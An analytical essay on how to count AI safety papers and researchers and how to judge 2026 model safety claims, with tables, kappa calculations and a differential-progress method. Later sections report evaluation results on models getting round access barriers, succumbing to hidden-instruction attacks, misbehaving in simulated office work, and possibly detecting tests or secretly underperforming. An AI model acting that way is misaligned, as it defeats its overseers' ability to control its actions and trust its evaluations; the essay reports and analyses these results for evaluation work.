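The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 topics and grades how central safety is to it on a seven-point scale. The tracker's developers publish the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone who disagrees with a label can check how it was reached. They acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and announced the results without a measured error rate.

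The model placed 53,466 papers outside the safety class. If 1% of those were wrongly excluded, correcting the errors would raise the safety total by about 535 papers, or 23%. A compiler who checks only the accepted papers will miss these errors.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used almost the same four classes and two newer DeepSeek models, but tested the labels more thoroughly. It covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that no safety paper named Black communities in its abstract. Citing Ren and colleagues, Silva put reliability in its own class so that general gains in reliability would not count as safety.

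Silva first used an inexpensive model to screen all the papers, keeping doubtful ones. Another model then read the remaining papers and classified safety in each as a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. Excluding papers in which safety was only a side note reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, or from 4.6% of all accepted papers to 3.1%.

That step was also the least reliable. A model from a different family agreed with 85% of the decisions on whether a safety or ethics paper should stay in, but most papers stayed in, so two careless readers would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

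κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. κ was 0.89 for the first screening. For this step it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. A statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels gave 0.79. One of the study's researchers reviewed 34 of the disputed decisions and sided with the original model in 29, although an outside reader would have been a better judge.

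### Recounting the papers step by step

The tracker's yearly figures show how quickly the safety class has grown:

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
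| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety papers make up 4.2% of the tracker's total over the whole period, but only 0.9% from 2019 to 2023. The overall share is higher than ETO's 2% despite the tracker's narrower definition, but it includes the boom years of 2025 and 2026.

The safety class includes 457 papers on alignment training, the topic closest to preference fine-tuning, and 298 on adversarial robustness. A sceptic can remove these and recount. The table shows such a recount for Silva's data, along with a very strict count that includes only four topics: scheming and deception, control (containing a model that may be working against its users), tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

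| What the count includes | Conference tracker | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 (4.2%) | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| Without alignment training | 1,871 (3.4%) | 1,784 (2.6%) |
| Without adversarial robustness either | 1,573 (2.8%) | 1,657 (2.4%) |
| Only the four strictest topics | 101 (0.2%) | 28 (0.04%) |

Removing both disputed topics cuts the tracker's total by about a third and Silva's by about a quarter. The threshold for how central safety must be to a paper had a larger effect on Silva's count, excluding 990 papers, compared with 525 in the two disputed topics. Compilers should therefore probably give more attention to that threshold than to whether RLHF counts.

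Removing a whole topic is also a crude way to apply the verdicts on preference fine-tuning and robustness. A paper that explains why preference training causes sycophancy could well be filed under alignment training, and would then be excluded along with every paper about a better win rate. Silva places alignment training under a heading that also mentions unlearning, so the count may also exclude some work on removing hazardous knowledge. The figures without the disputed topics are best read as low estimates.

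The bottom row mostly shows how little of this work appears at large conferences. The tracker found nine papers on control in eight years, while the 2025 shallow review lists 22 pieces of work on control for a single year, because it also covers preprints and blog posts. Counting under a narrow rule therefore requires searching more types of sources than counting under a broad one, to avoid missing much of the relevant work.

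#### Adding truthfulness and reliability

A broad count would add the tracker's separate class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The announcement of the results omits the size of this class, but the released data include a label for every paper, so anyone compiling the figures can count the papers in it. Every 558 papers would add one percentage point to the share. If the class were as large as the safety class, the combined share would be 8.3%.

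Counting all reliability research as safety research would be too broad for most purposes, since it includes work on general accuracy as well as work on abstention and calibration, which has a stronger case for inclusion. Excluding all of it would make the count depend on the type of model studied, because Silva's rules treat adversarial robustness as reliability research for narrow image classifiers and as safety research for language models. A research group that attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved into the safety class without changing its basic question.

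#### Does the growth depend on the disputed topics?

Alignment training and adversarial robustness alone do not explain the rise in safety's share of accepted papers after 2023. Even if all 755 of the tracker's papers on these topics appeared in 2024 or later, removing them would leave 1,358 safety papers among the 33,133 accepted from 2024 to 2026, a share of 4.1%. In 2023 the share was 1.5% with every disputed paper included. The actual share for 2024 to 2026 without these topics must be higher than 4.1%, because some of the 755 papers appeared earlier. Adversarial robustness was already the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

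Silva's data show a similar result. Safety's share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Removing all 525 disputed papers from the last two years would leave safety's share at 3.9%. This only partly confirms the earlier result, because the two projects cover several of the same conferences and use closely related models.

Some of the growth may come from researchers switching to language models or describing familiar work in safety terms, and the calculation can't rule this out. A model that classifies papers from their abstracts alone will tend to count the redescribed work as safety research. Adding the reliability class to the calculation would help test whether researchers switched. If that class shrank as the safety class grew, some of the growth would come from work moving between classes.

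A broad rule can make the field look larger but its growth look slower. If reliability research made up a steady 5% of papers, adding it would raise the 2023 share from 1.5% to 6.5% and the 2026 share from 8.3% to 13.3%, so the share would have roughly doubled instead of growing more than fivefold. ETO's broad count of articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the tracker's narrower count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, though from only nine papers.

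### Counting people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical safety organisations with 629 FTEs, or 604 after removing three that had closed. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and the evaluation group METR with 31. Another copy gives 620 instead of 604, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates for individual organisations.

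McAleese estimated about 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so the field apparently doubled in three years, or grew by about 26% a year. The curve fitted to the newer data gives 21%, which understates growth because the curve assumes each organisation always had its present number of staff. On that assumption, DeepMind employed 30 safety researchers when it was founded in 2010. Projecting the two rates forward a year gives about 730 to 760 FTEs for 2026, but a proper update would require recounting each organisation's staff.

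#### Why post-training staff cannot simply be added

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of the five AI companies it compares. But it also lists the post-training teams at most labs under "iterative alignment", and estimates that these teams have more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense".

Adding 500 post-training staff to McAleese's 604 would increase the field by 83%, to 1,104. But the two figures measure different things, because McAleese counted only full-time safety and interpretability teams, while post-training teams also teach models to write code, use tools and keep to a requested format. Even on a fairly generous view, only part of their work could count as safety research.

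Some people may also be in both figures. McAleese's entries for AI companies don't name individuals, so an outsider can't tell whether a researcher who trains models to refuse dangerous requests is among Anthropic's 40. If a compiler knew how post-training staff spent their time, the combined total would be

total = 604 + (post-training FTEs × share of time on safety) − FTEs counted twice

Suppose 500 people spend a fifth of their time on safety, and the count of 604 already includes 20 FTEs of that work. The total is then 684, or 834 if they spend half their time on safety. Companies could measure this share with a short staff survey, but outsiders have to guess it.

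McAleese's headline total of about 1,100 combines the technical researchers with roughly 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. Safety researchers plus post-training teams also happen to total about 1,100, so an overview that quotes "1,100 people in AI safety" should state which groups it includes.

The shallow review's estimates for other topics can't be added up either. It puts control at 5 to 50 FTEs and the monitoring of models' written reasoning at 10 to 100. The ranges are wide, and one researcher may work on both topics.

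### The charge that organisation counts are too low

Some critics think 604 is far too small. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at safety organisations, while many academics do safety research without using the label. The researcher put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, rather than the 10 listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed.

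McAleese accepted much of this. For example, someone who divides their time between ordinary benchmark work and new alignment methods would not appear in the count. If 2,000 academics each gave a tenth of their time to safety, they would add 200 FTEs, about a third of the published total. The list also includes some people at safety organisations who don't do safety research, but the critic expected the omissions to matter more.

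The conference papers support the critics. The tracker's developers searched the text of the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 from 2026. They estimate the search missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at these conferences rose from 48 to 744, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. Most of the growth must have come from people outside the organisations on such lists.

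Still, a count of authors would err in the opposite direction, by overstating the workforce. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors behind 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. A student who helped with one experiment counts as much in that figure as someone who has worked on safety for years. Converting authors into FTEs requires an estimate of how much time each person spent.

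One reader of McAleese's post tried to estimate the undercount from past revisions. The new data gave much higher figures for earlier years than the 2022 version had, as if McAleese kept finding people who had already been working on safety. The reader suggested that if this continued, the current figure would be too low by 50% to 100%, which implies roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But as McAleese replied, some of the revision came from assuming constant staff numbers, so this estimate probably overcorrects for missing people.

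McAleese's figure is a useful low estimate of full-time technical staff at recognised safety organisations, and an overview should describe it in those words. It gives little information about how many people do safety research as part of another job.

### A template for reporting the count

A compiler can avoid a single yes-or-no boundary by sorting papers into three tiers and publishing a total for each:

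| Tier | What belongs in it | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The main result concerns a safety failure, and greater capability alone would not explain it | Fewer successful jailbreaks with no change in ordinary accuracy or over-refusal |
| Mixed | A safety measure and a usefulness measure improve together, or the baseline can't separate them | A new fine-tuning method that reduces invented facts and raises reasoning scores |
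| Capability-led | The paper measures only usefulness or general accuracy, although its topic appears on lists of safety research | A preference loss with a higher win rate |

For theoretical work, which has no benchmark, coders can judge the problem the paper addresses and write a sentence explaining their choice.

Roytburg and Miller provide a partial precedent for the mixed tier. They used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and divided each paper's safety matches by its total matches. They classed a paper as purely safety if it scored 1, purely ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. Keyword matching would work badly for separating safety from capability work, because words such as "robustness" and "alignment" are common in both, so a person or a language model has to check what each paper measured.

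#### Two coders and an agreement figure

Two people should sort the same random sample of papers without seeing each other's decisions, and preferably without seeing author names or employers. If a language model labels the rest, they should also check a sample of the papers it rejected.

Suppose two coders sort 200 papers as follows:

| | Coder B: core | Coder B: mixed | Coder B: capability-led |
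|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: core** | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| **Coder A: mixed** | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| **Coder A: capability-led** | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agreed on 160 papers, or 80%. Each put 30% of the papers in core, 30% in mixed and 40% in capability-led, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4², or 34%. κ is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. The table also shows that they never confused core with capability-led, so any further work on the instructions should focus on the mixed tier.

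Raw agreement can look better than it is because it includes agreement by chance. If both groups of coders behind ETO's 75% agreement had marked 31% of the articles as safety research, chance would account for 57% agreement and κ would be only about 0.42.

#### Totals for each tier

The disagreements between coders give a simple range for each total:

| Tier | Both coders agree | At least one coder chose it | After discussion |
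|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 50 | 70 | 58 |
| Mixed | 40 | 80 | 61 |
| Capability-led | 70 | 90 | 81 |

A narrow count would report 58 papers and a broad one all 200. Counting only core and mixed work gives 119. The compiler should publish all three totals for every year, along with the number of papers searched, because a change in the mixture could otherwise look like growth in the field. Releasing the individual labels lets others apply their own rule. ETO's *Documentation* describes one way to do this, using safety tags that users can attach to records in OpenAlex, an open database of research.

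A count of people should divide each person's working time among the tiers, so that nobody counts as more than one full-time equivalent (FTE). A full-time engineer who spends 30% of the week on core work, 20% on mixed work and 50% on capability-led work would add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the three totals. Each entry should state whether the figure came from the organisation, a public staff page or a guess. The count could then include academics and part-timers, as well as a post-training team, without treating all of that team's work as safety research.

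## Judging claims that safety has improved

A rule for deciding which papers are safety research also affects which announcements count as safety progress. If factual accuracy counts as safety, almost every more capable model would be rated safer, and a company could announce a safety gain with nearly every release.

However, a model can become more accurate and still make more false statements. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Someone who counted only the correct answers would call the new model safer.

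### Three routes to safetywashing

Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work comes to be presented as safety work. The first is association, when people accept work as safety research because of who produced it. The second is public relations, when a company, especially one under pressure from the public or regulators, tries to look responsible by reporting safety measures that track capability. The third is grant applications, which researchers may word to appeal to safety funders.

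Ren and colleagues give a specific example only for public relations. It concerns BBQ, the bias test in which the text settles some questions and leaves others open. BBQ's designers included the settled questions as a comparison for the open ones, but Google DeepMind reported higher accuracy on the settled questions as a safety result. This is good evidence that the company used an unsuitable measure, but little evidence of its motives. Ren and colleagues themselves call it a mistake.

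Academic researchers with no product to promote can make the same mistake. Early studies of how well image classifiers handled blurred or noisy pictures used scores that adjusted for a model's general performance. According to Ren and colleagues, later papers drifted towards measures that correlated more closely with capability.

Their account of scalable oversight is the nearest thing to evidence for association. They write that it became popular among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, but that few other AI researchers took it up. They consider many of its methods to be repackaged capability work. But a topic can be popular in one social circle because its members noticed a real problem early. A better test would have reviewers classify the same papers with and without the authors' names, and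 measure how often the labels changed.

Ren and colleagues offer no data on grant applications. The incentive is plausible, and the growing share of conference papers classed as safety research is consistent with it, but that share would also grow if more people were doing safety research. Researchers could investigate by comparing how applicants describe the same project to a safety foundation and to a general science funder. Until then, it is fairer to ask whether a score would have improved anyway than to guess why someone reported it.

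### Safety measures in two 2026 releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model both the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world. The table shows some of the safety-related results the two companies reported, comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

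| New model | Measure | Earlier model | New model's result | Does it track capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Accuracy on BBQ questions that the text settles | 84.1% | 89.9% | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 99.9% | 100% | No; weakly negative in older models |
| Mythos 5.1 | Political even-handedness | 94.9% | 98.3% | Not known |
| Astra | HealthBench Professional, a test of helping clinicians | 60.5 | 64.7 | Probably |
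| Astra | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | Not stated as a number | Substantially fewer | Probably |
| Astra | Attacks through hidden instructions that succeed within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Not known |
| Astra | Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Not known |
| Astra | Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | Not known |

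"Probably" marks measures that resemble tests of knowledge or accuracy. "Not known" means that the correlation studies described earlier did not cover the measure.

BBQ accuracy is the clearest case. Desai and colleagues found that its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference was 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among newer ones, so the problem persists.

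They also checked which benchmarks in their collection developers had reported for 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6. They list no bias benchmark for the other eight releases. A reader looking for evidence about bias in GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have found a score that largely measures reasoning.

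Anthropic reports more for Mythos 5.1, separating the two kinds of BBQ question and showing whether wrong answers lean towards or away from stereotypes. On settled questions, this bias score moved from −1.84% to −0.91%, where zero means no lean. The separate political test compares how the model answers 1,350 pairs of prompts written from opposing points of view.

Recent Claude models answer almost every ambiguous BBQ question correctly. Only their accuracy on the unambiguous questions still has much room to rise, and that accuracy is known to track capability. If Anthropic's next model gains another five points on BBQ, the gain will probably reflect better reading comprehension rather than less bias.

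Neither company reported only improvements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure. Its overall behaviour was also slightly more misaligned than Claude Opus 5's. When Anthropic released Opus 5 earlier in the year, it described the model's results on harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias as comparable to Opus 4.8's. This is some evidence against the suspicion that companies present every new model as safer.

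Most of the evidence for Astra's better alignment concerns behaviour, so "capability relabelled as safety" describes it poorly. In the barrier test, for example, a model faces an obstacle, such as being denied access, and fails if it looks for a way round it. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training finished, so the model could not have trained on it. The company cautions that passing such tests does not show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

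A stronger objection to the alignment claim is that a capable model may notice it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Transformer, a news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI regards as better aligned may be a warning sign. If this is right, behavioural scores could rise with capability while the underlying tendency stayed the same. The published results can't settle the question, but they give a reason to treat a perfect score cautiously.

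### How well the benchmarks represent harm

Even a benchmark that doesn't track capability may be only loosely related to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Only 79 (38%) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or standard. For the rest, it is harder to know what a score means outside the test. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, may not halve the harm to users.

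They also found that 143 benchmarks, or 68%, tested single exchanges rather than longer conversations. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.3% of risky single requests but responded appropriately in only 60% of longer conversations. These results are for the model without the standard instructions that Anthropic gives it in its own app. The two tests use different scoring, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of conversation length, but a developer who ran only the single-request test would have missed most of the problem.

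Of the same 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate counts a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

They suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

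estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a large sample of real conversations, and hateful or toxic requests made up 0.14%. The formula gives about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hateful-content failures per 100,000 conversations, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. The formula estimates only how often failures occur, and a self-harm failure may well do more damage.

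### Absolute and differential progress

Suppose a new model makes 20 dangerous errors in every 10,000 medical answers, while the old one made 40. A patient who avoids a wrong dose is better off whether the improvement came from a safety team, a larger model or better textbooks in the training data. This is a safety improvement even if models' error rates correlate with their MMLU scores. A hospital choosing between the models has good reason to prefer the new one, and a regulator counting injuries should record the improvement.

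Absolute progress is the whole improvement in safety, whatever its cause. Differential progress is the part that rising capability doesn't explain, and it matters to a funder deciding whether a safety method deserves more money, or to a researcher predicting whether a problem will still exist in two years. A company can truthfully announce absolute progress, but it misleads people if it credits the whole improvement to its safety work.

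Absolute progress on one measure also doesn't mean that total harm has fallen. Roughly,

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average damage per failure

If the failure rate halves but people use the model three times as much, expected harm rises by half. Some of those people might otherwise have relied on a worse source of advice, so the comparison should include what they would have done without the model.

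Capability can also increase the damage from each failure. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, despite being better at almost everything, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement on the Astra launch, says that Astra is more robust and better aligned than its predecessor, and that it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

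The hidden-instruction attacks show how these effects can offset each other. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction by a factor of about 3.2. If a hijacked Astra could do more than 3.2 times as much damage as a hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected damage from the same number of attacks would still rise. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that ratio, and OpenAI added other safeguards that might reduce it. But the attack success rate alone cannot show that the new model is safer overall.

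Separate measures are therefore better than one combined safety score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, behaviour and the company's disclosures separately. Readers can then see when a model has become both harder to hijack and more dangerous if hijacked.

### Two checks for differential progress

#### Hold the base model fixed

The more direct check is to change only the safety method. For a training method, a developer would train two copies of the same pretrained model identically, except that one also gets the method. If the copy without the method scores 60 on a safety test and the copy with it scores 68, the method probably added about 8 points, provided the difference is larger than the usual variation between training runs. The developer should also report both copies' scores on ordinary capability tests.

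OpenAI's office-work test includes a comparison of this kind. The company tested each model with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The model was the same in both tests, so greater capability can't explain the difference. The comparison between Sol and Astra is much harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed the training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, among other things.

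For Astra, the policy reduced misaligned outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A method that helps one model a lot may do little for the next, so developers should repeat the check on each new model. Outsiders can test instructions like these, but they can rarely rerun a company's training without one step.

#### Compare the score with what capability predicts

When nobody can hold the model fixed, an analyst can estimate how much of the gain to expect from capability. The analyst plots safety scores against capability scores for a range of earlier models and fits a straight line. The slope of the line shows how many safety points usually accompany one extra point of capability. Then

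differential gain = actual safety gain − slope × capability gain

Suppose a company's new model raises capability from 50 to 70 and safety from 60 to 72, and the company announces a 12-point safety gain. If the slope is 0.6, the 20-point rise in capability predicts a safety gain of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The differential gain is 12 − 12 = 0, so the model scores higher on safety, but only by as much as its rise in capability predicts.

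The answer depends heavily on the slope:

| Slope | Predicted safety gain | Actual safety gain | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| −0.3 | −6 | 12 | 18 |

The last row represents a problem such as sycophancy, which, in Ren and colleagues' data, got worse as models became more capable. In that row, even an unchanged safety score would be a differential gain of 6 points.

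Individual models also scatter around the line. If they typically miss it by 4 points, the difference between two models will typically be off by about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so an apparent differential gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A straight line also works badly near the top of a scale. On one of OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of less than 4 percentage points, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the failure rate works better in such cases.

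A developer may have done safety work even if the differential gain is zero, because the slope may already include the effect of safety training on earlier models. An analyst who can't separate that effect from the rest of the slope should describe the result as "no better than the trend".

OpenAI's card contains just enough data for a very rough version of this check. HealthBench Professional can stand in for capability, since it probably tracks it:

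| Model | HealthBench Professional | Misaligned outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% |

Among the three older models, misaligned outcomes did not fall steadily as the health score rose. A straight line fitted to those three predicts about 17% for Astra, far above the 3.4% that OpenAI measured. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the check can't detect a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. But the improvement does look larger than capability alone would explain, which can't be said of the gain in BBQ accuracy.
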